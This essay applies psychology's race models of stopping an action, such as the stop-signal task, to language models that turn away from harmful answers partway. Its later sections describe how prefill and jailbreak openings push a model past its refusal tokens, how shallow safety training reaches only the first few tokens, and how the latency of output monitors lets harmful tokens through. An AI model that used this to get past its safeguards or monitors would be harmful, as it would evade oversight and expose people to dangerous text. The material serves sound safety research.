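# Stopping a language model's answer partway: race models of inhibition and the timing of self-correction

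## How stopping is modelled as a race

Response inhibition is the ability to suppress an action that has become inappropriate, such as stepping off the kerb as a car comes round the corner. Psychologists study it mostly with the stop-signal task, a laboratory test in which a person begins to respond to a cue but must cancel the response if a later signal arrives. They explain the results with a race model, in which the cue starts a go process and the later signal starts a stop process. The person cancels the action if the stop process finishes first and carries it out otherwise. Gordon Logan and William Cowan gave the model its standard form in 1984, and researchers have since applied it to ageing, attention deficit disorder, addiction and the brain circuits that control movement.

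Similarly, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes begins an answer it should not finish, such as instructions for hurting someone. It may still stop partway, and stopping sooner reduces the harm the text can do, but a model that stops readily will also interrupt harmless answers. Psychologists have fitted race models to people, monkeys and rats, but apparently nobody has fitted one to a language model. The comparison is therefore an analogy, and any figure that applies it to text is only illustrative.

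### The stop-signal task

*A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the task in which a person watches a screen and quickly presses the left key when an arrow points left and the right key when it points right. This is the go task. On a quarter of the trials, a pair of crosses replaces the arrow after a short interval, called the stop-signal delay, and the person must then withhold the press.

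Whether people manage to stop depends largely on the delay between the arrow and the stop signal. They nearly always hold back if the signal comes right after the arrow, but nearly always press anyway if it comes as the finger is about to move. The inhibition function relates the delay to the chance that people respond despite the signal, and it rises from near zero at very short delays to near one at very long ones.

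The experiment is older than the theory. Logan, Van Zandt and colleagues (2014), in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action*, trace it to a study that Margaret Vince published in 1948. Vince's participants could not stop once the stop signal was delayed by more than 50 milliseconds, as Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan recount in *The Stop-Signal Paradigm*. In 1966 Lappin and Eriksen found that people slowed their ordinary responses, and by doing so kept the share of responses they failed to stop constant across delays. Slowing down is a sensible strategy for participants, but it causes problems for experimenters because a person who waits to see whether a stop signal will come has less and less to cancel. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore advise laboratories to keep stop signals to a minority of trials, make their timing hard to predict, and tell people not to wait.

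The go/no-go task is a simpler test that resembles the stop-signal task, but a single cue tells the person either to act or to refrain, so the choice comes before any response is under way. Weber, Kemp and Hinder (2026), in *Has stopping stopped making sense?*, describe the go/no-go task as a measure of restraint and the stop-signal task as a measure of cancellation, since every stop-signal trial opens with a cue to act. Cancellation can come after the muscles have begun to respond. On some trials in which the person doesn't press the key, electrodes over the finger muscles detect a contraction that starts and then fades. In healthy young adults, the fading typically begins about 160 ms after the stop signal.

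### The independent race model

Logan and Cowan meant their theory to cover thought as well as movement. In their account a control signal, which can be an outside stimulus or the person's own error, starts a stopping process that races against whatever the person is doing or thinking at the time. For the stop-signal task the rule is short. The action escapes when

go time < stop-signal delay + stop time.

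Go time runs from the arrow to the key press. Stop time, usually called the stop-signal reaction time, runs from the stop signal to the end of the stop process. The delay is on the right-hand side because the stop process starts that long after the arrow. With a delay of 300 ms and a stop time of 200 ms, the stop process finishes 500 ms after the arrow, so it doesn't prevent key presses made before then.

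Go times vary from trial to trial even for one person doing one task. The simplest version of the model lets them vary and holds the stop time fixed at a constant *s*. Write F(*t*) for the share of go times shorter than *t*. Then, at a delay of *d*,

P(escape) = F(*d* + *s*).

The distribution of go times forms a curve over a time axis, and a vertical line marks the moment the stop process finishes. The area under the curve to the left of the line is the chance of an escape. A longer delay moves the line to the right, which increases that chance.

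A constant stop time is implausible, and the full model drops it. Let *f*(*t*) be the density of go times (the height of the hill at *t*) and G the cumulative distribution of stop times, so that G(*t* − *d*) is the chance that the stop process has finished by time *t*. The escape probability becomes

P(escape) = ∫ *f*(*t*) [1 − G(*t* − *d*)] d*t*.

The formula multiplies the likelihood of each possible go time by the chance that the stop process is still running at that moment, then adds up the results.

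This calculation relies on two assumptions. Context independence means that the distribution of go times is the same whether or not a stop signal appears. Experimenters can't observe the full set of go times on stop trials, because some of the responses never happen, but if this assumption holds they can use the distribution from ordinary trials. Stochastic independence means that on any one trial the go time carries no information about the stop time, so a slow go process is no more likely than a fast one to be paired with a slow stop process. In *Towards Dependent Race Models for the Stop-Signal Paradigm*, Colonius, Jahansa and colleagues (2023) write the probability that the go time is at most *a* and the stop time at most *b* as the product of the two separate probabilities. This permits the multiplication inside the integral.

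Despite its name, the independent race model does not require functional independence, as Logan and colleagues point out, so a factor that changes the speed of going can also change the speed of stopping. A harder task may slow both processes on average, and the formula still works within each condition. Verbruggen and Logan (2015), in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping*, cite a review in which most stop-signal studies satisfied the two assumptions the model does need, though their own experiments and several others showed clear violations.

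Matzke and her co-authors also leave out a ballistic component, a last stretch of the action that must run to completion once launched. They call this omission unrealistic but tolerable for key presses, since in experiments, any such stretch comes very late and is very brief.

The model is convenient because it requires no particular shape for either distribution. This generality is also a weakness, because the model relates delays, response times and escape rates to one another without specifying how the go and stop processes work. It can therefore describe a difference between two people but not explain it. In their 2014 version, Logan and colleagues try to fill this gap by treating every runner as an accumulator, a process that gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. A runner may be slower because it gathers evidence at a lower rate or because it has a higher threshold. They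 expected task difficulty to change the rate and a person's strategy to change the threshold, and their fits to two data sets largely supported this. On that account, people who slow down in anticipation of a stop signal have raised their threshold for going.

### A worked example

Suppose a person's go times are normally distributed, with a mean of 500 ms and a standard deviation of 100 ms, and the stop time is always 200 ms. These figures are invented but not far from laboratory measurements. At a delay of 200 ms, the stop process finishes 400 ms after the arrow, which is one standard deviation below the mean go time. About 16% of go times are shorter than that. The same calculation applies to longer delays.

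| Stop-signal delay | Stop process finishes at | Actions that escape | Mean go time of escaped actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 16% | 347 ms |
| 300 ms | 500 ms | 50% | 420 ms |
| 400 ms | 600 ms | 84% | 471 ms |

The calculation can also be run in reverse to find how late the signal can come if 95% of actions must still be stoppable. The stop process has to finish before all but the fastest 5% of go times. In a normal distribution the 5% point lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 335.5 ms. Subtracting the 200 ms that stopping takes leaves a latest delay of about 136 ms. At that moment the average action still has about 364 ms to run, far more than the stop process needs. The signal has to come this early because go times vary and nobody knows in advance which actions will be quick. For 99% of actions to be stoppable, the latest delay drops to about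 67 ms.

Changing one parameter at a time shows how each affects the inhibition function. If the mean go time rises to 600 ms, the function moves 100 ms to the right, and the 95% limit rises from 136 ms to 236 ms. If the stop time rises to 300 ms, the function moves 100 ms to the left, and the limit falls to about 36 ms. If the standard deviation of the go times rises to 150 ms, the midpoint stays at a delay of 300 ms but the slope flattens. A quarter of actions are then completed despite a stop signal at 200 ms, a quarter can still be stopped at 400 ms, and the 95% limit falls to about 53 ms.

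An escape rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how good someone is at stopping. At a delay of 300 ms, the person with a mean go time of 500 ms fails on half of trials, while someone with a mean of 600 ms and an identical stop process fails on 16%. Matzke and colleagues warn against judging stopping ability by this rate alone when comparing patients with healthy volunteers.

The last column of the table shows the model's most useful prediction, which is that escaped responses should be faster than ordinary ones because only fast responses escape. If the stop time is constant, the escaped responses are the ordinary distribution with its slow tail cut off, so their mean is lower. As the delay grows, the cutoff moves later, more of the slow responses escape, and the escaped mean rises towards the ordinary 500 ms. Colonius and colleagues give a stronger prediction that also holds when stop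 times vary. At any moment after the arrow, the share of escaped responses already made should be at least as large as the share of ordinary responses already made. The two distributions should match for the very fastest responses, which finish too early to be stopped, and then diverge.

Experimenters check this prediction before they calculate anything else. Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating a stop time for any participant whose escaped responses are slower on average than the ordinary ones. This pattern suggests that the stop signal disturbed the go process, or that the two processes were not independent in some other way.

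### Estimating a time nobody can observe

The duration of a successful stop can't be measured directly, because no key is pressed and no event marks the end of the stop process. Heathcote and Matzke, in *Winner takes all!*, present the stop-signal task as a model case of how psychologists infer a hidden quantity from visible ones. The go times on ordinary trials, the stop-signal delays and the escape rate are all recorded, so the duration of the stop process is the only unknown left in the equation.

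The integration method solves this problem directly. In an example from Verbruggen and colleagues, a person completes 200 ordinary trials and fails to stop on 45% of stop trials. The researcher ranks the 200 go times from fastest to slowest and picks the 90th, because 90 is 45% of 200. If the stop process beats all slower responses and loses to all faster ones, it must finish at about that time. Subtracting the average stop-signal delay gives the estimated stop-signal reaction time. For the invented person above, the method gives the right answer at every delay. At a delay of 200 ms, for example, 16% of actions escape, and 16% of go responses are faster than 400 ms, so the estimate is 400 minus 200, or 200 ms.

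Most laboratories adjust the delays from trial to trial, typically adding 50 ms after each successful stop and subtracting 50 ms after each failure, which drives the escape rate towards one half. When going and stopping each win half the races, the mean go time roughly equals the mean delay plus the mean stop time, so subtracting the mean delay from the mean go time gives an estimate of the stop time. This mean method is popular because it is easy, but it becomes inaccurate when the go times have a long slow tail, as real ones usually do. In simulations by Verbruggen and colleagues, the integration method was generally less biased. They recommend at least 50 stop trials per person for comparing groups, and advise against estimating an individual's stop time when the escape rate is below 25% or above 75%.

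The integration method treats the stop time as constant when it actually varies, and this distorts its estimates. If the invented person's stop times vary normally around 200 ms with a standard deviation of 50 ms, the same calculation gives about 211 ms at a delay of 200 ms and about 189 ms at a delay of 400 ms, even though the stop process is the same at both delays. Matzke and colleagues report the same downward drift in real data and attribute it to the same cause, which is why researchers who use several fixed delays average the estimates.

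Small choices in the analysis can matter more than that. In *Countermanding saccades in children*, an experiment on stopping eye movements, one form of the integration method gave an average stop time of 157 ms and showed no significant relation with age. A modified form assigned the longest possible response time to ordinary trials on which a child failed to respond, and left out the shortest delay. It gave longer estimates and showed a clear tendency for older children to stop faster.

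On some trials, called trigger failures, the stop process never starts, however much time it has. Some people sometimes fail to stop even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, which a slow stop process explains poorly. If the stop process fails to start on one trial in ten, at least 10% of actions escape at every delay, so no signal, however early, will stop 95% of them. The standard methods cannot detect trigger failures, so they attribute the extra escapes to slow stopping and overestimate the stop time. More elaborate statistical models can separate the two, and this has changed conclusions. Heathcote and Matzke describe work on schizophrenia in which patients did worse at the task mainly because the stop process failed to start. A slower stop process was not needed to explain the results.

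Researchers infer the stop-signal reaction time from a model, and Weber and colleagues stress that it does not measure any one mechanism in the brain. It includes the time taken to notice the signal, interpret it and act on it, plus the key's small mechanical lag. The measure is valuable because it lets researchers compare the time taken to stop with the time taken to go.

### How a language model writes

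A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Software first splits the user's request into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the list at each position using the lists at earlier positions. The lists that the layers produce are the model's hidden states. From the final hidden state at the last position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text.

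Each token thus depends on the request and on everything already in the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × P(token 3 | request, tokens 1 and 2) × …

One entry in the vocabulary is an end-of-answer token, which stands for no word and ends the answer when the software picks it. Suppose someone asks which planet is the largest, and the model gives "Jupiter" a probability of 0.9, then a full stop 0.7, then the end-of-answer token 0.8. The bare answer "Jupiter." comes out about half the time (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50), and the rest of the time the model writes something else or adds a detail. The end-of-answer token has some probability at every step, even mid-sentence, so a language model can mechanically stop anywhere. It can also stop in substance while continuing to write, by producing a sentence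 that abandons what came before, although the basic loop has no way to take a token back.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest phase, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. After this phase, the model continues a harmful document about as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that human raters or other models score highly. Safety training is the part of this later work that aims to keep the model from helping with harmful requests, usually by teaching it to refuse them, sometimes with a reason or an offer of safer help. It changes the weights so that, after a harmful request, the tokens of a refusal become likely and the tokens of compliance unlikely.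 The model produces a refusal in the same loop as any other answer, because this kind of training doesn't add a separate checkpoint that inspects the text on its way out.

The loop also runs on text that the model did not write. Prefill is text that someone else places at the start of the model's answer for the model to continue. Programmers use it, for example, to open an answer with a bracket so that the rest comes out as structured data. The model computes the next token after a prefill exactly as it would after its own tokens, even if it would almost never have picked the supplied words.

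Researchers who study stopping use prefill to put a model partway into an answer that it would otherwise have refused to begin. The harmful prefix is the harmful text already in the answer when they measure the chance to stop. Its depth is the number of answer tokens already written, excluding the request and the reasoning that many current models write before answering. Researchers can set the depth at 5 tokens or at 500, let the model continue, and record how often it turns away from the harmful text. A harmful prefix can also arise without prefill, when the model happens to sample an unlikely first word and the later tokens follow from it.

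Researchers can also train a small classifier on the model's hidden states to predict, for example, whether the text so far is harmful. Its predictions may be accurate even while the model continues writing as before.

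## From human stopping to a model writing text

The independent race model assumes that the processes of going and stopping don't affect each other, so whether a person responds depends only on which finishes first. Brain recordings and larger data sets have since shown that the two processes are not fully independent even in people, and nothing obvious would keep them independent in a language model. A key press is also a poor stand-in for a model's answer because it is over in an instant. Typing and speech are closer, since a typist or speaker who stops partway has already produced some of the output.

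### What later work changed in the race model

A monkey's brain has some neurons that shift the gaze and others that hold it still, and the two groups inhibit each other. Yet monkeys' stopping fits well with a race model in which the go and stop processes are independent. In *Inhibitory control in mind and brain*, Boucher, Palmeri and colleagues (2007) used a small network with one go unit and one stop unit to explain how interacting neurons could produce this behaviour. Activity builds up in each unit and suppresses the other, and the eyes move if the go unit reaches a threshold. To match the data, the stop unit had to have almost no effect for most of the stop-signal reaction time and then suppress the go unit strongly and quickly. On this account, the two processes run independently until near the end, which is why the independent race model works.

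Hans Colonius and Adele Diederich solved the same puzzle differently in 2018. They kept context independence, which means that a stop signal leaves the distribution of go times unchanged, but they gave up stochastic independence. In their model, the go time and stop time on a trial are as negatively related as possible, so the fastest go process is always paired with the slowest stop process. Neurons that suppress each other would tend to produce such pairings, because a strong start by one side weakens the other.

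How go and stop times are paired affects how early a stop signal has to come. Suppose the invented person from the worked example, whose go times average 500 ms with a standard deviation of 100 ms, has stop times that average 200 ms with a standard deviation of 50 ms. An action escapes when the go time minus the stop time is less than the delay. That difference averages 300 ms, with a standard deviation of about 112 ms if the two times are independent (the square root of 100² + 50²) and 150 ms if they are perfectly opposed (100 + 50). At a delay of 200 ms, about 19% of actions escape if the times are independent and about 25% if they are opposed. The latest delay at which the person can still stop 95% of actions is about 116 ms with independent times and about 53 ms with opposed times. Negative dependence flattens the inhibition function, so near-certain stopping requires a much earlier signal.

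Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2021) tested context independence in *Severe violations of independence in response inhibition tasks*, using 860,568 trials from 675 people. If context independence holds, escaped responses should be faster than ordinary ones, especially at short delays. The researchers compared each escaped response with the ordinary response on the trial just before it, which removes slow drifts in speed over a session. At delays under 200 ms, the escaped responses were slower on average. Trigger failures cannot explain this, because a go process that runs alone takes its usual time. The stop signal must have slowed the go process without stopping it.

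The evidence is clearer in the pooled data than in any one experiment, since only 6 of the 25 conditions showed a significant violation by themselves. About half of the stop trials in these data had a delay of 200 ms or less. When Bissett and colleagues left out the delays below 200 ms, the estimated stop time became significantly shorter in 24 of the 25 conditions. The violation also tended to be larger when people had to stop for some signals and ignore others, which keeps the going and stopping processes active together for longer, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. The simple race model is therefore least reliable for early stop signals, where it predicts that stopping succeeds most often.

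Trigger failures require a smaller repair. If the stop process fails to start on a share *q* of trials, then

P(escape) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × P(the go process wins the race).

Suppose the invented person's stop process fails to start on one trial in ten and otherwise takes exactly 200 ms. A researcher who overlooks the failures and uses the integration method will estimate a stop time of 213 ms from a delay of 300 ms, 230 ms from a delay of 200 ms, and 283 ms from a delay of 100 ms. The error grows as the delay shrinks because the race produces few escapes at short delays, so trigger failures account for most of the escapes there.

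It can be hard to tell a process that starts late from one that runs slowly. In *A Cautionary Note on Evidence-Accumulation Models of Response Inhibition*, Matzke, Logan and Heathcote (2020) point out that the patients in the schizophrenia work had uniformly longer stop times as well as trigger failures. The original analysis attributed the longer times to lapses of attention that delayed the start of the stop process, but needed extra assumptions to rule out slower stopping. Accumulator models should be able to separate the two, because they have one parameter for when a runner enters the race and others for how it runs. However, when Matzke and colleagues simulated experiments of realistic size, they could not recover the parameter values they had put in. The 2014 study that introduced one such model had 2,160 stop trials per person, while a more typical data set they discuss had 144.

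Much of the stop-signal reaction time has little to do with inhibition. The signal takes time to travel from the eye to the brain, and a changed command takes time to reach the muscles. During this interval people respond as if no signal had appeared, so researchers can measure it by finding when responses on stop trials start to become less frequent. In recent measurements of volunteers pressing buttons, the interval averaged 192 ms of a 266 ms stop-signal reaction time and accounted for 40% of the variation in that time between people. For eye movements it was 60 ms of 174 ms. The interval was the same when volunteers were told to ignore the signal, which suggests that a signal first causes automatic interference and that deliberate stopping follows. A dim signal, a slow hand or a slow button can therefore make someone's self-control look worse.

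The race model is still useful for describing many kinds of action. As Logan and Irwin (2000) point out, it fits key presses, hand squeezes, typing, and arm and eye movements, which suggests that the same principles govern them all, though different processes may stop them. Similarly, a race model that fits a language model's text could suggest at most that the same principles apply, not that the same process stops it.

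### Stopping in typing and speech

In 1982 Logan ran four experiments in which experienced typists had to stop as soon as they heard a tone or saw the display change. The typists usually stopped before the last letter of the word they were typing, though more reliably for some word lengths than for others. The number of letters they typed after the signal did not depend on how many were left in the word. These results held for single words and for sentences, and they are evidence against the idea that a skilled typist launches a whole word at once. If that were so, typists who had begun a word would almost always finish it, whatever its length, and they would type more letters after an early signal than after a late one, because more of the word would remain.

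Salthouse (1985) cites this work for the view that the unit of typing is seldom larger than two or three keystrokes. In his own sample of 29 typists, the median gap between keystrokes was 174 ms. If stopping takes 200 to 300 ms, a typist at that speed would type one or two more letters after a stop signal. Cohen (2008) reports that typing speed was unrelated to stopping speed in Logan's experiments, so faster typists should type more letters before they stop. With a stop time of 250 ms, someone who types a letter every 100 ms would type two or three more, and someone who takes 250 ms per letter would type one.

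Salthouse blanked the screen while typists were copying text from it and asked them to continue for as long as they felt confident. They typed about 13 more characters, often ending on a complete word. In other tests, they could keep up their normal speed with about five characters visible at a time, and the timing of a keystroke depended on about two of the letters before it. Salthouse was not testing stopping, and his typists had no reason to stop. But together with Logan's results, the figures suggest that a typist can have a dozen letters in mind and still stop after typing one or two of them.

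A speaker has to notice an error before stopping because of it, whereas the signal in most stop-signal experiments is a tone or a shape that people can hardly mistake. According to the influential perceptual loop theory, speakers detect errors by listening to themselves with the same system they use to understand others, and they can check a silent plan of the next words as well as the words they have spoken. Slevc and Ferreira (2006), in *Halting in Single Word Production*, tested this theory with a stop-signal task. Students named drawings of common objects as quickly as they could. On a quarter of trials, they heard a word other than the object's name shortly after the drawing appeared, and had to stop. The researchers counted a trial as stopped if the student produced no more than two speech sounds.

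The students stopped on 38.7% of trials when the word sounded unlike the object's name, but on only 20.8% when it began in the same way, such as "landing" for a picture of a lamp. The estimated stop times were 284 and 356 ms, respectively. Stopping was no harder when the word had a related meaning, such as "candle", than when it was unrelated. Part of the difference arose because "landing" and "lamp" don't differ until the third sound, so a listener has to hear that much before noticing the mismatch. When Slevc and Ferreira printed the words on the drawings instead, so that all the letters appeared at once, the rates were 37.2% and 32.2%. The remaining gap suggests that similarity itself also slows detection, and so that a speaker's stop time depends on how closely the mistake resembles the intended word in sound.

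People can also stop some words before saying them. Slevc and Ferreira describe a 1982 experiment that induced people to swap the first sounds of two words. Swaps that would have produced a taboo word were rarer than other swaps. When people avoided a taboo swap, their skin showed a stronger electrical response, as if they had formed the taboo phrase and suppressed it.

Outside the laboratory, nobody supplies a stop signal. In *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, Levelt (1983) collected 959 spontaneous self-repairs from 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots, and measured how far each speaker went on after the mistake. One who said "left" instead of "pink", for example, added three more syllables before breaking off with an "uh". Speakers generally interrupted themselves promptly after noticing a problem, sometimes partway through a wrong word, but they tended to finish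 correct words. They noticed problems more often towards the end of a phrase. Speakers also interrupt long wrong words more often than short ones, as expected under a race model, because a long word gives the stop process more time to finish.

Levelt considered two ways speakers might detect their own errors. In a production theory, the processes that build the sentence also detect errors in it. In a perceptual theory, speakers have access only to the result, as sound or inner speech, and parse it as they would anyone else's speech. Levelt preferred the perceptual theory because it needs no second set of error detectors and because people seem to have little access to the intermediate steps of producing speech.

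However, speakers who add a few words after noticing an error may be using the time to prepare a better ending, so those words are not a pure measure of slow stopping. *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech* gives timings for 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many corrections came too soon after the speaker broke off for any existing model, including Levelt's, to explain. The callers must have planned these corrections while they were still talking. *Error Monitoring in Speech Production* (2001) describes a computer model that plans the interruption and the repair in parallel.

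Zhao, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibitory control of speech production in the human premotor frontal cortex*, recorded directly from the cortex while people spoke continuously and then stopped at a visual cue. The sites that became active during stopping were mostly distinct from those that controlled the movements of speech. This partial separation gives the idea of a race between two processes some anatomical basis in people.

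### The point of no return

If an action ends in a ballistic stage, the start of that stage is its point of no return. Whether such a stage exists depends on what one measures. De Jong, Coles and colleagues (*In search of the point of no return*, 1990) recorded brain potentials, muscle activity and the response itself in six people, and found that the participants could interrupt a response at any time. The study also found evidence of two ways to interrupt a response, one of which acts on the central processes that prepare it. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* reports a threshold nearer the fingertip. The force on a sensor can begin to change without a movement following, but a movement always follows once the change passes a certain level.

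Researchers have also looked for the limit in movements that people start whenever they like. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to monitor people's brain activity in real time and give stop signals as they prepared to move. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* summarises the results: people could cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 ms before it began, but not if it came later. They could cancel even after the start of the slow build-up of brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement. *Probing for Intentions* cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 130 ms.

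Such figures give the latest time at which a stop signal can arrive and still work. The action itself can be cancelled until slightly later, because stopping takes time. If stopping takes 200 ms, a signal that arrives less than 200 ms before a movement will fail even if the movement has no ballistic stage. The 2016 result is therefore compatible with a very short ballistic stage. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* adds that the limit probably varies from trial to trial and that it may be impossible to tell, on a single trial, whether it has passed.

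A model in *Looking before you leap* makes the distinction explicit. It divides the response into an early portion that the person can still revoke and a later ballistic portion. The stop succeeds if

stop-signal delay + stop time < point of no return.

The rule now depends on whether the stop process finishes before the action becomes irrevocable, rather than on when the key is pressed. The same question naturally applies to harmful text.

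### The race in tokens

In a written answer, depth in tokens can take the place of time. Let *H* be the depth at which the harmful content becomes usable, *D* the depth at which the harm is detected, and *L* the number of further tokens written before the halt takes effect. The stop succeeds if

*D* + *L* < *H*.

Suppose an answer becomes usable to a wrongdoer at 90 tokens. If detection comes at 40 tokens and the halt takes another 15, the harmful text ends at 55 and the stop succeeds. If detection comes at 80, the text runs to 95 and the stop fails, even though the answer might otherwise have continued for hundreds of tokens.

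The symbols do not correspond exactly to the quantities in the stop-signal task. Nobody presents a signal, so nothing marks the start of the stop process. The text becomes recognisable as harmful at some depth, and detection happens there or later. *D* therefore combines the stop-signal delay with the part of the stop-signal reaction time that people spend noticing the signal, and *L* covers the rest of that reaction time. Detection could occur in the model or in a monitor, a classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model.

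*H* is less definite than the time of a key press. An insult does its harm within a few tokens, whereas a long set of instructions may be useless without a quantity that comes near the end. An expert can fill in missing steps that a novice cannot, so the same text can have a lower *H* for the expert. Harm can also build up gradually, and then a stop too late to prevent all of it may still reduce it. The inequality reduces all this to a yes or no, and anyone who uses it in an experiment has to say how they set *H*.

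If *H* varies from answer to answer, as go times vary from trial to trial, the chance of an escape is

P(escape) = P(*H* ≤ *D* + *L*).

The values in the table are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. *H* is normally distributed with a mean of 120 tokens and a standard deviation of 40. In the last column, the stop process never starts in one answer out of five.

| Depth at detection | Escapes if the halt takes 10 tokens | Escapes if the halt takes 40 tokens | Escapes with a 10-token halt and 20% trigger failures |
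|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 16% | 23% |
| 80 | 23% | 50% | 38% |
| 120 | 60% | 84% | 68% |
| 160 | 89% | 98% | 92% |

The race model predicts that stopping succeeds less often as detection comes later, which is why the columns rise. It also predicts that *D* and *L* matter only through their sum, so detecting the harm 30 tokens sooner helps exactly as much as halting 30 tokens faster. The answers that aren't stopped in time should tend to be those that become usable early, just as the responses that aren't stopped in the laboratory tend to be the fast ones. With a 10-token halt and no trigger failures, detection must come by about 44 tokens to stop 95% of these answers, even though the average answer is then still 76 tokens from becoming usable. If the trigger fails in one answer out of five, no detection depth can achieve 95%.

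Success at stopping could fall as fewer tokens remain even if a model has no fixed halting time. Consider a model with no delay and a constant 1% chance of turning away at each token. If 100 tokens remain before the content becomes usable, it fails to turn in time in about 37% of answers. The failure rate rises to about 61% with 50 tokens left and 90% with 10, because the model has fewer chances to turn. A model with a fixed halting time of 10 tokens would never turn during the 10 tokens after detection, whereas one with a constant chance would sometimes turn at the first. To tell these accounts apart, an experimenter needs to record where the model turned as well as whether it stopped.

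### Where text differs from movement

People use partly separate brain areas for speaking and for stopping, but a language model computes everything it might write next in the same layers. At each step, the probabilities of continuing the harmful text, turning away from it and writing anything else add up to one, so when the probability of continuing rises, less is left for turning away. This is closer to Colonius and Diederich's race model with negative dependence than to an independent race. If the resemblance holds across whole answers, the curve of escapes against depth will be flatter than an independent race implies, and reliable stopping will require earlier detection. An outside monitor is closer to being independent of the model because it has its own weights, although it reads the same text.

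Experimenters have to assume context independence in people, because no one can go through the same trial twice, but they can examine it directly in a language model. They can restore the same harmful prefix, run it once with a warning and once without, and compare the probabilities of every next token. They can also see more of the stop process. When a model makes a course-correction, turning away from harmful text it has begun in the same answer, they can count how many tokens into the answer this happens.

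Text can also show a stop that came too late. In the laboratory, a stop process that finishes after the key press leaves the same record as one that never started. A model, however, may complete the harmful content and then withdraw it or warn against it. This delayed correction suggests that a stop process ran and lost the race, whereas an answer with no correction looks more like a trigger failure. Neither inference is certain, because the finished content may itself have caused the correction, and an answer may end before a slow stop process can affect it.

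A more serious difficulty is that each token a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, whereas pressing a key does not usually make a person more determined to press it. A long harmful prefix might make further harmful text more likely, since the model learned in training to continue documents in the way they began. It might also make a turn more likely by giving the model more evidence that the answer is harmful. The race model includes neither effect and bases its prediction only on how much room is left. The measured curves of stopping against depth, which a later section examines, combine the effect of the remaining room with that of the prefix.

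An experiment could separate them by holding the remaining distance constant. It would compare two harmful answers that are each 50 tokens from becoming usable, one 20 tokens long so far and the other 200. If detection and halting times are the same for both, a plain race predicts equal success at stopping. If the longer answer is harder to stop, the prefix itself makes the model more likely to continue, and if it is easier, the extra text helps the model detect the harm. The two answers would have to match in subject and style as far as possible, because long answers differ from short ones in more than length.

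People get some feedback too, since speakers hear what they have just said. Levelt's perceptual theory is a fair first description of a language model in this respect, because the text the model has written returns to it as input. Developers can also read the model's hidden states while it writes, so they can put an alarm inside the production process, a kind of check Levelt thought speakers lacked.

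Depth is also different from clock time. If a server waited a minute between two tokens, the probabilities of the next token would not change, whereas a person given an extra minute would almost certainly use it to stop. Faster hardware makes a model write its answer sooner but does not change the depth at which it stops itself. In Logan's experiments, typists' stopping speed was unrelated to their typing speed, so faster typists typed more letters before they could stop. The same applies to a monitor that runs alongside the model and takes a fixed time to respond. A monitor that needs 200 ms lets through 4 more tokens when the model writes 20 tokens a second, and 20 more when it writes 100. *L* therefore depends on hardware speed for a monitor, but not for a model that stops itself.

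Sensory and motor delays make up most of a human stop time, but a language model has no equivalent delays. Each new token passes through all the model's layers before the next one appears, so the model could in principle detect harm and turn away at the next token. A large *L* would therefore need some other explanation, such as a tendency to finish the current sentence. Human stop times in milliseconds can't be used to estimate how many tokens a model should need to stop.

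Finally, software can delete text that a model has written but no one has seen, whereas a person cannot undo the physical act of pressing a key. The point of no return comes when a person reads or copies the text, or when another program acts on it. If a model acting as an agent writes a command to delete files, the harm occurs when the computer runs the command, and the software can discard it before then. *H* therefore depends on the system around the model as well as on the words. When an answer appears on the screen token by token, *H* is the token that completes the usable content. Holding text back before display moves the point of no return later.

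## The view that the opening words decide

Anwar and colleagues wrote in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (April 2024) that language models "empirically lack a 'course-correction' ability", so a model that began its answer by agreeing to a harmful request would probably go on to fulfil it. Many jailbreaks, or methods of getting round a model's safety training, worked by producing an agreeable first sentence. Anwar and colleagues suspected that safety training changed the model's choice of tokens only near the start of an answer, and that later in the answer the model behaved much as it had before the training. They suggested teaching models to recover from such an opening or to erase what they had written. They also mentioned the simpler defence of preventing the agreeable opening, for instance with a filter.

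That report described the models of early 2024, not a permanent property of language models, but the view behind it still has serious support. On this view, the first few tokens largely settle whether an answer will be harmful, so developers should concentrate on the request and the opening words. In terms of the race model, the stop process starts within the first few tokens or not at all. A harmful prefix longer than that would nearly always lead to a trigger failure, however much of the answer remained.

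### How far safety training reaches into an answer

The main evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers, just enough to produce a refusal. They studied two small open models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma 7B. Both companies also published the base models, which have not had safety training, so the two versions can be compared directly.

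Both trained models refuse with stock phrases. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues had the base models continue from phrases like these. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and they counted only the 5s as harmful. Without an added opening, the base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 16.4% after "I cannot" and to 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base Gemma, the same two openings lowered the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%, respectively.

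Five words therefore made a model with no safety training look almost as safe as a trained one. This is probably because, in ordinary text, people who write that they cannot do something seldom go on to do it, and the base model has learned this pattern. Safety training can use the pattern by making the opening words of a refusal likely and changing nothing else.

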